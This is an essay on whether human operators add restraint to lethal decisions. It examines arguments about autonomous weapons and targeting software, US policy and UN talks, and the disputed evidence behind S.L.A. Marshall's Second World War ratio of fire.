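# How much restraint human operators supply in lethal and high-stakes decisions

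## The claim that a human operator adds restraint

Human control of a weapon means that a person decides whether to attack, or can at least overrule the decision. Governments, armed forces and campaigners have argued since 2013 over how much human control the law should require. Meanwhile, software has taken over more of the work of finding targets and, in some weapons, the firing as well. One common argument for keeping a person involved is that most people, unlike machines, are reluctant to kill, so a human operator will prevent some deaths that ought not to happen.

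Stated that way, the claim can be tested against evidence. Some of that evidence is eighty years old and concerns whether infantrymen fired their rifles, and some dates from 2026, when officers were approving targets that software had proposed. Interpreting it requires attention to who makes the claim, what they mean by it and what would count against it.

### Who makes the claim

The campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch develops this claim at length in *Heed the Call* (2018), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. *Heed the Call* argues for a ban on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. It bases its legal argument on the Martens Clause, which has appeared in treaties on war since 1899 and applies "the principles of humanity" where no specific rule exists. Those principles require soldiers to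 keep killing to a minimum, and Human Rights Watch thinks judgement and feeling help them do it. Judgement lets a soldier see which course will kill the fewest people. Feeling gives the soldier a motive to choose it, because most people, according to Human Rights Watch, have an "innate resistance to killing", which moves them to obey the law and sometimes to spare people whom the law would let them kill. A machine has no such resistance, and the organisation doubts that a programmer could copy it.

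Human Rights Watch presents most people's supposed inborn resistance to killing another human being as a finding of empirical research. Its footnote cites one page of *On Killing* (1995) by Dave Grossman, a retired US Army Ranger, who wrote that the resistance is so intense that many soldiers will die before they can overcome it. The footnote also includes a similar sentence from Armin Krishnan's *Killer Robots* (2009). Human Rights Watch cites an article by the lawyer Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, for the further idea that this resistance protects life beyond what the law demands.

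This is weak support. Neither quotation includes a count or an experimental result, and Grossman's theory relies on the "ratio of fire", the US Army historian S.L.A. Marshall's disputed figure for the share of infantrymen who fire their weapons in an action. Even if Grossman is right about the trait, it may not reduce wrongful deaths, because someone can hate killing and still do it, or hold back at the wrong moment.

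Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) extended the organisation's 2018 case to policing and emphasised "human compassion and judgment", a phrase from the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights. It argues that a police officer can relate to a suspect as a fellow human being, read his intentions from his face and voice, and talk him down, so that lethal force stays a last resort. Much of this concerns seeing the situation correctly, which is different from being unwilling to shoot. Human Rights Watch conceded in 2018 that immunity to fear and anger would have some advantages. In 2025 it also acknowledged that soldiers and police violate people's rights, "sometimes egregiously", but replied that people also uphold those rights every day and can be held accountable when they do not.

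Two Israeli law professors, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), make a stronger version of the argument in *Programmed to Obey*. They grant for the sake of argument that an autonomous weapon might follow the laws of war as well as soldiers do, or better. But they object that those laws permit force against legitimate targets and never require it. Soldiers can use less force than the law allows, and people live because they do. A weapon that applies force wherever the law allows would remove that restraint. Shany and Shereshevsky draw on Heyns, who had argued that lives someone could have spared will be lost.

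Their illustration comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who collected stories of soldiers who chose not to shoot an enemy they had a right to shoot, including one who was bathing and another who was smoking. In the best-known story, set in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell did not fire at an enemy soldier who ran along the top of a trench in full view, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell wrote that a man in that state is "visibly a fellow-creature".

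This case for human operators combines two arguments. The first is that if machines replaced soldiers, armies would go from selective use of lawful force to full use of it, and more people would die. The second is that the soldier's choice matters in itself, even if he spares someone on a whim, because neither side then faces an outcome fixed in advance. Data on how often soldiers show mercy could test the first argument but could not refute the second, which matters more to Shany and Shereshevsky. They accept that the case might be overridden by machines that dramatically reduced the harm of war, or by machines built to hold back where the law would let them fire. However, they see few signs that any state plans to build the latter, and they add that a weapon made to mimic people could pick up fear and vengefulness along with mercy. They also report an objection from the legal scholar Kevin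 Jon Heller that anyone who counts the soldier's compassion must also count the occasions when it fails and he deliberately kills a civilian.

### In, on and out of the loop

An operator's role in the decision affects restraint as much as the operator's feelings do. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until someone approves. With a human on the loop, the system attacks unless someone stops it. With humans out of the loop, nobody can intervene between activation and attack.

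Hesitation has opposite effects in the first two arrangements. Suppose an operator freezes because she can't bear to be responsible for a death. If she is in the loop, the attack doesn't happen and the target survives, but if she is on the loop, it goes ahead without her and he is killed. Reluctance to kill protects the target of an on-the-loop system only if it is strong enough to make the operator intervene quickly.

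Much of the software now in military use is decision-support software rather than a weapon. It proposes or ranks options, such as targets, for a person to accept or reject, so it keeps a human in the loop by design. Shany and Shereshevsky see an important moral difference between such software and an autonomous weapon, because someone still chooses. They also note critics' reply that automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, can make the choice a formality.

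### What restraint is not

Restraint means not using force that one is able, and often permitted or ordered, to use. Many attacks fail to happen for other reasons, and from a distance these cases look the same as restraint.

A rifleman who doesn't fire may be sheltering in his foxhole out of fear, may have seen nobody to shoot at, or may be following rules of engagement, the orders on when and against whom troops may use force. An analyst who calls off a strike because the "rocket launcher" on her screen is a length of drainpipe has shown accuracy rather than restraint, since she would have approved the strike had the launcher been real. Orwell's story is often cited as the best example of restraint, but his reasons were mixed. He wrote in the same passage that he was a poor shot, unlikely to hit a running man at a hundred yards, and that he held fire only partly because of the trousers.

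Each cause carries over differently to new weapons. Fear of being shot mostly disappears when the operator sits thousands of kilometres away, and so do the cowering and panicky firing it causes. Better sensors provide more opportunities. Engineers can write many rules into software and improve its accuracy. Unwillingness to kill is the only one of these causes that Human Rights Watch says a machine cannot have, so the claim depends on that unwillingness having some effect.

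Many people also want human control for reasons of dignity or responsibility. They argue that a machine treats its victim as an object because it cannot understand the worth of a life, or that someone should answer for an unlawful death. Neither argument depends on whether operators show restraint.

### Five conditions

For a human operator to add restraint in the way these authors suppose, five things have to be true together.

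1. The person is unwilling to kill. Training, hatred or simple habit may have worn the unwillingness away, or it may not have been there to begin with.
2. The unwillingness survives distance, group pressure and orders. Someone who could not use a bayonet may manage a keyboard perfectly well, especially with a crew alongside and a superior waiting.
3. The person has the information, time and authority to stop the attack. An operator with ten seconds and one blurred image can be as merciful as anyone alive and it will make no difference.
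4. The holding back falls on wrongful attacks. Reluctance that stops attacks at random leaves the same proportion of wrongful ones among those that go ahead.
5. A machine in the same place would do worse. This is a comparison, and stories about merciful soldiers give only half of it.

Reviewers who feel no reluctance can still be worth having, because they may catch mistakes. But the argument for them then rests on accuracy, and it holds only as long as they spot errors better than the software does.

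The condition that advocates most often take for granted is that a human would show more restraint than a machine. A machine feels no pity, but it also has no life of its own to protect. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that it could therefore wait where a frightened soldier would shoot. Whether it would be set to wait depends more on commanders and engineers than on the machine.

### How to measure it

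The veto rate is the share of proposed attacks that the human reviewer stops. On its own, it is very weak evidence of how much restraint the reviewer adds.

Suppose software proposes 1,000 strikes. Fifty are wrongful, meaning that the law forbids them or the software has misidentified the target. The other 950 are rightful. One reviewer is squeamish and vetoes 10% of each kind. Another vetoes 60% of the wrongful strikes and 2% of the rightful ones.

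| | Wrongful strikes stopped (of 50) | Rightful strikes stopped (of 950) | Veto rate | Wrongful share of strikes that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 0% | 5.0% |
| Vetoes 10% of everything | 5 | 95 | 10% | 5.0% |
| Vetoes 60% of wrongful, 2% of rightful | 30 | 19 | 4.9% | 2.1% |

The squeamish reviewer has twice the veto rate and stops a sixth as many wrongful strikes. For each of those, 19 rightful ones are lost as well. The strikes that remain are as bad, one for one, as if nobody had reviewed them; there are simply fewer. Only the other reviewer shows discriminate restraint, meaning restraint that stops wrongful attacks more often than rightful ones. (Some of those vetoes may come from accuracy, of course. The table records what a reviewer stops and leaves out why.)

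Shany and Shereshevsky could fairly object that vetoing the 95 lawful strikes was not a waste, since any of the targets might have been a man holding up his trousers. That seems right when the target threatens nobody. But when he is about to fire on a village or a patrol, sparing him means other people die, and a reviewer who vetoes one strike in ten regardless does not distinguish between the two cases.

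Real records seldom contain enough information to fill in the whole table. The vetoed column is usually blank because investigators may look into a strike that killed the wrong people, but nobody investigates a strike that did not happen. A low veto rate can mean that the reviewer approves proposals without properly checking them, or that staff threw out the bad ones earlier. If only 5 of the 1,000 proposals were wrongful, a perfect reviewer would veto just 0.5 per cent. A high veto rate can also mislead, because algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right, would increase vetoes and could be mistaken for conscience.

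### What policy rests on it

American policy relies on this claim less than one might expect. The governing text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, dates from 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that its guidelines aimed to reduce failures "that could lead to unintended engagements", which is a concern about accuracy. The key requirement in the 2023 revision is that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits on developing the weapons.

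Requiring human judgement does not necessarily require a person at the trigger. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Pentagon read the policy as allowing it to replace human beings with human judgement. On that reading, a commander could exercise the judgement when he sends the weapon out, hours before it finds anyone, with no operator in place to change his mind just before it fires. In June 2026, in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed defence official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive's requirement of appropriate judgement does not guarantee that.

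By then the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* had given the Secretary of War 90 days, until early September 2026, to update the directive again, and had ordered a review every year after that. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been building an organisation to fight with these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that a memo had set deadlines for the new command, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it.

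Members of Congress make the claim about restraint more openly. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes it "easier to kill people", and so easier to go to war. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". She is responsible for some of the AI provisions in the Senate's annual defence bill. As of June, the bill would have barred the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase comes from the directive, and neither the bill nor the directive's key sentence specified what the judgement would consist of.

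Campaigners want a firmer rule, and in 2025 Human Rights Watch proposed a treaty that would require meaningful human control over the use of force. It would ban weapons that operate without such control and weapons that target people. Meaningful human control has no agreed definition, but Shany and Shereshevsky take it to mean that an operator, whether in the loop or on the loop, can intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement. At least 129 countries supported negotiating some kind of binding instrument.

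The main forum for such a treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and which works by consensus, so a single government can block any text. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting them. But the week-long conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the result to opposition from the United States and Russia.

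## Marshall's ratio of fire in the Second World War

The belief that most people resist killing gets much of its authority from an estimate by S.L.A. Marshall, a Detroit newspaperman who had spent the war as a US Army historian. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he wrote that no more than 15 to 25% of American infantrymen fired their weapons in a given action. He thought the rest held back largely because of an inner resistance to killing. The estimate and the explanation need to be tested separately, because most men might have fired and hated doing it, or few might have fired because they had nothing to shoot at.

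### What Marshall claimed

Marshall counted a man as a firer if, at any point in an engagement, he had thrown a grenade or shot at the enemy or an enemy position with any weapon from a carbine to a machine gun. On average, Marshall wrote, "not more than 15 per cent" had done so, and in the most aggressive companies one man in four had. In another passage he used a stricter test. He told commanders to expect no more than a quarter of their men to "strike a real blow", and he included men who fired for a while and then stopped in the other three quarters. The figures are compatible only if 15% is usual and a quarter is the most that good troops reach. The historian Fredric Smoler quoted both passages in *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn't Shoot* (American Heritage, 1989), the article that put the doubts about Marshall on the front page of the New York Times.

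The men who didn't fire had not run away. Marshall stressed that some of them had accepted the same risk of death as everyone else, so cowardice alone would not explain why they didn't fire. He made one large exception for men on crew-served weapons, such as machine guns, which take more than one man to work. These men fired dependably.

Marshall's main explanation was that the average healthy man has an "inner and usually unrealized resistance toward killing a fellow man" and will not take life of his own accord if he can turn away from it. The Canadian military historian Robert Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, treats this as a theory about an inborn trait, as do most of Marshall's followers. But Marshall also wrote that civilisation teaches a man to fear aggression so deeply that the fear can keep him from firing without his noticing. That sounds like upbringing,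 which varies from one society to another. Elsewhere he blamed fear, which makes the body inert, and the tendency of most people in any office or workshop to let a minority do the work. In a passage reprinted in History News Network's *Why Does the NYT Continue to Cite Historian S.L.A. Marshall*, he also cited Army psychiatrists, who had found that fear of killing caused more battle failures than fear of being killed.

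Marshall regarded the resistance as a defect. On his account, it stopped men from firing even at enemies trying to kill them, and every attacker they spared was free to shoot at the man in the next foxhole. Such restraint would be indiscriminate, closer to the squeamish reviewer's random vetoes of strikes than to Orwell's refusal to shoot the man holding up his trousers. The ratio concerns shots at armed opponents, nearly all of them lawful targets, so we can't infer from it whether the same reluctance would have protected a prisoner or a civilian.

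### The interviews

Marshall said the figure came from talking to soldiers straight after they had fought. He began on Makin, an island in the central Pacific where American troops landed in November 1943. A forward unit had fought off a Japanese counterattack in the dark, and afterwards nobody, including the commanders, could say how the night's events fitted together. The commanders assembled the survivors, and Marshall questioned them as a group for several hours a day over four days, letting the men correct one another's accounts. He compared the resulting account to a jigsaw puzzle with no missing pieces.

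Marshall used this method from then on. He reached Britain in late June 1944 and interviewed airborne troops who had returned from Normandy, then units that had fought at Arnhem and Bastogne. By his own standard, covering one day of combat required questioning an infantry company for two to four days. In *Men Against Fire* he wrote that he had held such interviews with "approximately four hundred infantry companies" and called the exercise a systematic collection of data. His grandson John Douglas Marshall quotes both claims in *Reconciliation Road*.

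Even hostile critics like Marshall's group interviews, but they dispute what he said he had learned from them. Roger Spiller, the Army historian who did most to discredit the ratio, credited Marshall with popularising the technique, and the Army's National Training Center in California was using a version of it when Smoler wrote. During the war, other Army historians, including Forrest Pogue and Hugh Cole, also interviewed soldiers near the front.

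### What the Army did with the book

In *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, the historian John Whiteclay Chambers (2003) partly credits Marshall's book for changes in infantry training that aimed to make more men fire. One of Chambers's witnesses remembered the book as required reading at the Infantry School at Fort Benning in the early 1950s. Marshall himself said the changes had worked, reporting that more than half of the infantry fired in Korea.

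Its effect on weapons may have been as large. In *SLAM-FEST*, a podcast of the US Army War College (Ford, Engen and colleagues, 2021), Matthew Ford, who studies the history of small arms, said that weapons designers already knew that soldiers shot badly, but that the infantry took too much pride in its marksmanship to accept it. Marshall gave the designers a slogan, and once officers accepted that something was wrong with how men used their rifles, analysts could measure the problem and engineers could propose solutions, including weapons that fired a salvo so that a hit depended less on the soldier's aim. Engen called this the best defence of Marshall he had heard. But it is a defence of Marshall's usefulness, not his accuracy, and Ford said he could not tell how real the original problem had been.

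The historians John Keegan, Max Hastings, Richard Holmes and Russell Weigley also repeated the number in well-known books. Smoler checked what they relied on and found no source other than Marshall.

A story told by Spiller suggests that Marshall's ratio still influenced American soldiers in Vietnam. In 1971 a new American lieutenant went out with a South Vietnamese patrol and walked into an ambush. The experienced soldiers took cover to get their bearings, but the lieutenant jumped up and emptied his magazine before an American captain tackled him and asked what he was doing. The lieutenant said he had been trained that only a quarter of troops fire in combat, so he had to set an example.

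### Looking for the count

Harold Leinbaugh, who had commanded a rifle company in Germany and later worked for the FBI, went looking for the source of the number. He found the claim absurd and insulting, and one of his old sergeants wondered whether Marshall thought they had "clubbed the Germans to death". Leinbaugh asked how many six-man patrols you would have to send out before you got one or two men willing to shoot. If each man independently had a 15% chance of firing, nobody would fire in more than a third of such patrols.

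Such anger proves little. Leinbaugh's company took more than 150 prisoners in its first battle and, by his estimate, killed or wounded another fifty Germans, but twenty-five determined men with machine guns and artillery support might have done that. His research was more damaging to Marshall. He took his suspicions to Spiller, of the Army's Combat Studies Institute at Fort Leavenworth, who had been forming his own. Spiller published the results in 1988.

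Spiller began with the inconsistent number of companies interviewed, which was about 400 in the book, 603 in lectures Marshall gave at Leavenworth and "something over 500" in 1957. Even the lowest figure was impossible at Marshall's own pace of two days per company, since 400 companies would have taken 800 days. Marshall had about 320 days between his arrival in Britain and the German surrender, enough for some 160 companies if he never rested or travelled. Spiller calculated that, on generous assumptions, Marshall would have finished the four hundredth company in October or November 1946, at about the time he was writing the book.

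Calculating a ratio of fire requires finding out who fired, but John Westover, the captain who assisted Marshall in Europe and usually sat in on the interviews, could not remember him ever asking. Spiller found no hint in Marshall's letters that he was collecting statistics, and no calculations in the surviving field notebooks. Leinbaugh found one set of interview notes in the archive of a Maryland National Guard division. The soldiers in them repeatedly mention firing, but nobody asks how many did. Spiller concluded that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention".

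Chambers added a new witness fifteen years later. Frank Brennan was a lieutenant in Korea in April 1953 when his division assigned him to escort Marshall, by then a celebrated columnist and a reserve brigadier general, to men who had just been in action. On the two or three occasions Brennan went along, Marshall sat in a bunker with about half a dozen enlisted men for an hour or two, promised them anonymity and asked where they had been, what they had seen and what the others had done. He wrote only a few cryptic notes. Brennan thought the method very effective for reconstructing a fight, but he remembered the subject of firing coming up only incidentally. Having read *Men Against Fire*, he asked Marshall whether the percentages were supportable. Marshall assured him that they were, but Brennan told Chambers he was not sure he had got a definite answer about whether Marshall had tried to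 quantify them.

Brennan's memory is almost fifty years old and comes from another war, and Marshall may have worked more thoroughly in 1944. It still shows how little such a session could yield. Six men cannot report on a whole company, and Marshall did not interview casualties, who may have been among the most active soldiers. Chambers concluded that Marshall probably guessed, choosing one quarter because his argument needed a dramatic statistic. Marshall claimed to have filled some 800 notebooks in his career. Researchers have found only a few, and if Brennan's experience was typical, the missing ones would add little evidence.

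Marshall's reputation for accuracy doesn't make up for the missing evidence either. He wrote that he had become the youngest officer in the American army in France in 1918 and had led troops in combat as a teenager. Leinbaugh found records showing that Marshall received his commission in April 1919, months after the armistice, and that his regiment had built roads and delousing stations. Marshall also wrote that the Army had given him a staff, a van, a helicopter and three sergeants in Korea, but Brennan recalled a lieutenant, a jeep and sometimes a driver.

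### The shooting on Makin

The most awkward evidence against Marshall comes from Makin, the one battle that everyone agrees he investigated in depth. In his posthumous memoir, *Bringing Up the Rear*, he described nervous, inexperienced troops there firing at anything that moved and at many things that did not. According to Engen, Marshall decided not to report this at the time because he already believed that too little firing was the serious problem of modern infantry.

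The Army's official history of the battle nevertheless describes the overfiring. Two colleagues edited and partly rewrote that history from Marshall's manuscript, and it is unclear whether they added the passage or he had written it down after all. Just after daylight, a man from an engineer unit ran along the shore shouting that there were 150 Japanese in the trees. Soldiers all around began firing into trees and bushes. When someone questioned him, he admitted that he had seen no enemy and had only heard shooting. Officers shouted to the men to stop, but the men kept firing.

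The panicked shooting at Makin doesn't show what proportion of men fired, since a minority can make a great deal of noise. But it is hard to reconcile with a general inhibition against firing, and Marshall's failure to mention it damages his case more than the shooting itself does. If he set aside an observation that didn't fit while on his first assignment, he may have gone on doing so. Makin also bears on the wider question of what people add to decisions about force, because fear had removed whatever restraint the soldiers there had, and they fired without waiting to find out what they were shooting at.

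A wartime survey of American soldiers also gives some reason to doubt Marshall's ratio. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer and his team asked what mistakes newly arrived replacements made in combat. Respondents mentioned shooting before seeing a target far more often than freezing or lack of aggression, and experienced men made all these mistakes much less often. Stouffer attributed the early shooting to poorly controlled anxiety. The survey recorded opinions about errors and did not count shots, but if four in five men had failed to fire at all, their comrades would probably have mentioned that most often.

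### The case for Marshall

Westover, whose testimony had done so much damage, was also Marshall's best defender. In his letter in American Heritage's *U.S. Infantrymen Under Fire*, he readily conceded the statistics. He called the 400 or 600 interviews "an obvious exaggeration" and said Marshall had put a number on something he could not quantify. But Westover thought Marshall had conducted perhaps a hundred interviews in the war and had read scores more by other field historians. Westover, who had shared Marshall's jeep, thus contradicts Spiller, who had told Smoler that he could find no sign of company-level interviews anywhere.

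Westover also explained why nobody asked soldiers whether they had fired. An interviewer who wanted an honest reconstruction let the men tell the story without interfering. Asking a group of soldiers who had fired yesterday, he said, would be like asking schoolchildren who had brushed their teeth. Any judgement about firing had to be drawn from the accounts. He also corrected Spiller's report of their conversation, saying that from their first meeting he and Marshall had discussed what proportion of men fired, comparing Marshall's inquiries in the Pacific with Westover's combat experience in Africa and Italy.

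So Marshall may have formed an honest impression from many conversations and then presented it as a measurement, which is far better than inventing it. But a listener's expectations easily influence such an impression, and Westover conceded that seeing several divisions while they were still inexperienced might have influenced him and Marshall too much.

Westover believed that a large share of American soldiers were not aggressive. He had seen men who skulked, moved only under direct orders, or would rather go to the guardhouse or a psychiatric ward than face fire. These men were trying not to die, and nothing in his letter suggests that they minded killing Germans.

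Other defenders appealed to the book's reception. Dave Grossman, whose *On Killing* depends heavily on the ratio, published a reply to Marshall's critics in 2009. By Engen's account, Grossman relied on the number and importance of the people who had believed Marshall, and accused the critics of attacking, out of academic snobbery, an old soldier who could no longer fight back. A reader made a better argument in a letter to American Heritage, saying that officers fresh from combat accepted the premise in 1947, when they could easily have contradicted it, and would have objected then if it had been badly wrong. Another correspondent in the magazine, who had enlisted during the Korean War, offered a different explanation for their silence, which was that Marshall was an icon and an officer who wanted promotion did not question him.

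Several veterans disputed Marshall's claim once they had nothing to lose. James Gavin, who had commanded the 82nd Airborne Division, told Leinbaugh that all of his infantry had fired and that he knew because he was there. A veteran of the 12th Infantry Regiment, writing in American Heritage's *Marshall Continued*, called the charge spurious for his own regiment, based on his five and a half days in Normandy. Like Marshall, neither man had counted who fired. Gavin's 100% is as round a figure as Marshall's quarter and rests on the same sort of authority.

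The missing notes leave the share of men who fired unknown. Engen found some independent evidence for Marshall's complaint in wartime reports, nearly all of them American, in which officers worried that infantrymen were not firing. Some of the same reports praise men for holding their fire or criticise them for shooting too much. This record is consistent with low shares of men firing in some American companies on some days, but not with a constant 15 to 25% across the European and Pacific theatres, or with the universal law of human behaviour that Marshall drew from that figure.

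Marshall's grandson had no obvious reason to defend him, since Marshall had cut him off for leaving the Army as a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War. When the charges of fraud appeared, the grandson investigated them and, according to Chambers, sided with Marshall's supporters. He said that papers by his grandfather and other combat historians in the Marshall collection at El Paso confirmed the theory. American Heritage stood by Smoler's article, but its editor, Byron Dobell, conceded that Marshall "may or may not have been right".

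### One action per man

Engen is most useful when he stops disputing Marshall's figure and asks what would follow if, as Marshall claimed, only 15 to 20% of riflemen took part in every action.

Marshall's evidence showed less than he thought. He went where the main fighting was, seldom stayed more than a few days with a company and had no time to return. At best, he learned what thousands of men had done in one action each. He could not know whether the men who held back in that action had also held back in earlier ones. His theory depends on their having done so always, or nearly always, because it describes a type of man who will not kill if he can avoid it.

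Take a company that goes through ten actions, with 20% of its men firing in each. Quite different companies could produce that record.

| How the firing is spread among the men | Share who fire in any one action | Share who have fired at least once after ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| The same men fire every time | 20% | 20% |
| Half the men never fire; each of the others fires in 40% of actions | 20% | about 50% |
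| Every man fires in 20% of actions, independently | 20% | about 89% |

The last figure follows from a man's 80% chance of staying silent in any one action. His chance of staying silent in ten straight actions is 0.8^10, or about 0.107, which leaves an 89% chance that he has fired at least once. Half the company would have fired by the third or fourth action. In all three companies, an interviewer who arrived after any single fight would find that four men in five had not fired. He might conclude each time that most soldiers will not shoot, but in the third company nearly all of them would do so within ten actions.

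Real companies probably fall somewhere between the extremes. Men differ in nerve, and a man carrying ammunition has fewer chances to shoot than a man with an automatic rifle. Following the same men through ten actions would also have been hard. Leinbaugh's company went into battle with 200 men and had taken 200 casualties by the end of the war, which left few of the original soldiers to interview.

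Follow-up interviews would have shown who held back, but not why. If the same four men in five stayed silent every time, they might have been unwilling to kill, more frightened than the rest, or assigned jobs that kept them from shooting. If different men fired each time, the cause could have been a shortage of targets or a reluctance that every man shared and overcame one time in five. Finding the cause requires evidence about moments when a man could have fired and did not.

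### Why a rifleman might not fire

Engen divides the possible reasons for not firing into deliberate and involuntary ones. A man may hold fire on purpose because he has nothing to shoot at, has orders or training to wait, is shirking, or has a tacit understanding with the enemy to leave each other alone. He may also fail to fire because of fear, exhaustion or a resistance to killing. Engen reports credible documentary evidence for all of these reasons except a resistance to killing.

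A shortage of targets probably explains much of Marshall's low ratio of fire. Infantry in 1944 fought dispersed and hidden, so soldiers trained to shoot at a visible man might seldom see one. A former rifleman, writing in American Heritage's *Marshall Continued*, found the one-in-five figure believable for this reason. He said everyone he knew was eager to get an enemy soldier in his sights, but the Germans kept out of view as carefully as the Americans did. He added that having to clean a rifle after firing it made soldiers think twice about shooting.

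A soldier's position in the attack also affected whether he had occasion to shoot. Leinbaugh pointed out that in a textbook assault a division keeps one of its three regiments in reserve, each attacking regiment keeps back a battalion, and so on down to the platoon. He estimated that 1,500 of 13,000 men would be moving against the enemy. (His own steps give a lower number, since eight companies of 125 make 1,000 men even before the reserve platoons are subtracted.) Marshall interviewed companies that had fought, so most of these reserves do not affect his figure. But one platoon in each assaulting company was waiting behind, and if Marshall counted those men, he included some who had no occasion to shoot.

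Engen favours fire discipline, the practice of withholding fire until it will do some good, as the explanation for soldiers not firing. Firing gives away a soldier's position, which can get him killed against experienced opponents, and uses up ammunition he may need later. Leinbaugh said that most veteran American units enforced fire discipline tightly. Engen's fullest evidence comes from Canadian training and combat records, so it supports this explanation better for Canadians than for the Americans Marshall studied. The explanation still undermines an assumption Marshall's reading depends on, that not firing is always a failure, because soldiers in a good company may be holding their fire as they should.

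Fear and exhaustion certainly kept some men from firing. Westover had met such men, and historians have studied battle exhaustion at length. But fear also made some soldiers on Makin fire at trees, so it cannot by itself produce a steady ratio. Tacit truces fit the American case worst, because they develop on quiet fronts where each side has learned that the other will leave it in peace, and Marshall was asking about engagements. Engen notes that even where truces existed, they had as much to do with soldiers not wanting to die for no reason as with not wanting to kill.

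The remaining explanation is a resistance to killing. The clearest evidence for it would be a soldier who had a loaded weapon, an enemy in plain view, no order to wait and little fear for himself, but still did not shoot. Orwell in his trench comes close, though he had other reasons too. Such moments surely happened to American infantrymen as well, but a ratio of fire does not distinguish them, because it counts a man who spared an enemy the same as a man who never saw one. The psychiatrists Marshall cited did ask about motives, but their patients were men who had broken down and were a poor sample of those who had not.

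The machine gunners in Marshall's account offer the closest thing to a test of why riflemen didn't fire, but the result is ambiguous. If reluctance to kill kept the riflemen from firing, the gunners presumably felt it too, and something about serving a weapon together overcame it. But Tom Bruscino of the Army War College, speaking with Ford and colleagues, thought the greater activity of men with heavier weapons needed no explanation, since an infantry unit fights by combining its weapons and a rifle is the wrong one to use in many situations. On his view, the gunners fired more because firing was their job. Marshall's reading would be more worrying for anyone who counts on reluctance to restrain the operators of modern weapons, since many of them also work in crews.

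## Firing and killing in other armies and later wars

Marshall presented his ratio as a law of human behaviour, so it should hold in other armies. Canadian and British infantry fought the Germans in the same campaigns as the Americans, with similar equipment, and both armies investigated how their men used their weapons.

### Canadian and British records

The fullest Canadian evidence is a set of questionnaires for infantry officers. *Against A Noble Lie* (Book and Sword, 2021), a review of Engen's book about the questionnaires, says the respondents were captains, majors and lieutenant-colonels returning to Britain from the continent, who answered within a few weeks of leaving the fighting. The army wanted to improve training during the war, so an officer whose men would not shoot had good reason to mention it.

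Engen reviewed more than 150 of the forms and found that officers who commented on the volume of rifle fire typically complained that there was too much, and none complained of too little. Most thought their men's fire effective, especially against the counterattacks that followed every advance. A few mentioned soldiers who took no active part, but they were discussing combat fatigue or raw replacements.

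The Canadian Army trained its men to hold their fire. An instructors' manual of 1944 cited an estimate that each casualty in the previous war had taken 75,000 rounds of small-arms ammunition, and told instructors that accuracy mattered, not volume. General Harry Crerar warned his corps in 1943 that poorly trained troops opened fire too soon in their first action. A training memorandum of May 1944 told soldiers to wait "even if you are frantically excited", advice the army would not have needed if its men could hardly bring themselves to shoot.

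Still, the officers' silence about non-firing is weaker evidence than it looks. Marshall believed commanders had failed to notice the problem, and later wrote that junior leaders in the Second World War took it for granted that most of their men would fire. Canadian officers who shared that assumption would not have mentioned non-firing in their answers.

That objection is weaker against the Weapons Technical Staff Field Force, a British organisation with a Canadian wing that studied how infantrymen used and misused their weapons. Its teams began work in North Africa in 1942. Between June 1944 and May 1945 they studied more than 100 rifle companies in north-west Europe, interviewing private soldiers as well as officers. They learned that the Sten submachine gun was unreliable, that soldiers liked the Lee-Enfield rifle, and that units in defence held their fire until the Germans were close.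 They do not appear to have found large numbers of men who never fired. Engen concedes that the absence of such complaints is not positive evidence that men fired, but these teams were as well placed as Marshall to notice if many did not.

There may be similar evidence from New Zealand. A reader commenting on Engen's *Killing for their Country*, a 2008 article that Small Wars Journal reposted in 2012, reported that Howard Kippenberger had reviewed the question and had not found support for Marshall's claims. Kippenberger was a brigadier who later worked on New Zealand's war history.

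Nobody in any of these armies counted who fired, so there is no Canadian or British ratio to compare with Marshall's. Stouffer's American survey recorded complaints of early shooting but did not count who fired either. All of this does show that people looking for faults in infantry worried mainly about nervous men firing at nothing. Their armies valued the restraint of waiting for a proper target, which soldiers had to learn.

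### More firing in Korea

Marshall went to Korea for the Operations Research Office, a US Army research body at Johns Hopkins University, and studied about 50 actions fought between November 1950 and March 1951. He wrote in *Commentary On Infantry Operations and Weapons Usage in Korea* (1951) that willing participation was "more than double World War II averages" where the terrain allowed it. When companies defended a perimeter at night, most of the men present fired.

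According to the foreword, the work "is not statistical", and the passage on firing gives no count. Marshall did count the men whose carbines had misfired at any time in Korea. He asked for a show of hands in each company and reported results from 30% to 85%.

Slightly firmer numbers for Korea come from a US Army Infantry School analysis, which Timerover51, a contributor to a role-playing-game forum, has posted in part. It put 12 to 20% of men in the group that fired and also showed some initiative, and another 25 to 35% in the group that took some part in the firing. The total is 37 to 55%, so the 55% that writers usually give for Korea is the top of the range. These percentages are also only loosely comparable with the 15% from the earlier war, because they refer to all the men engaged in a fight and the 15% refers to riflemen.

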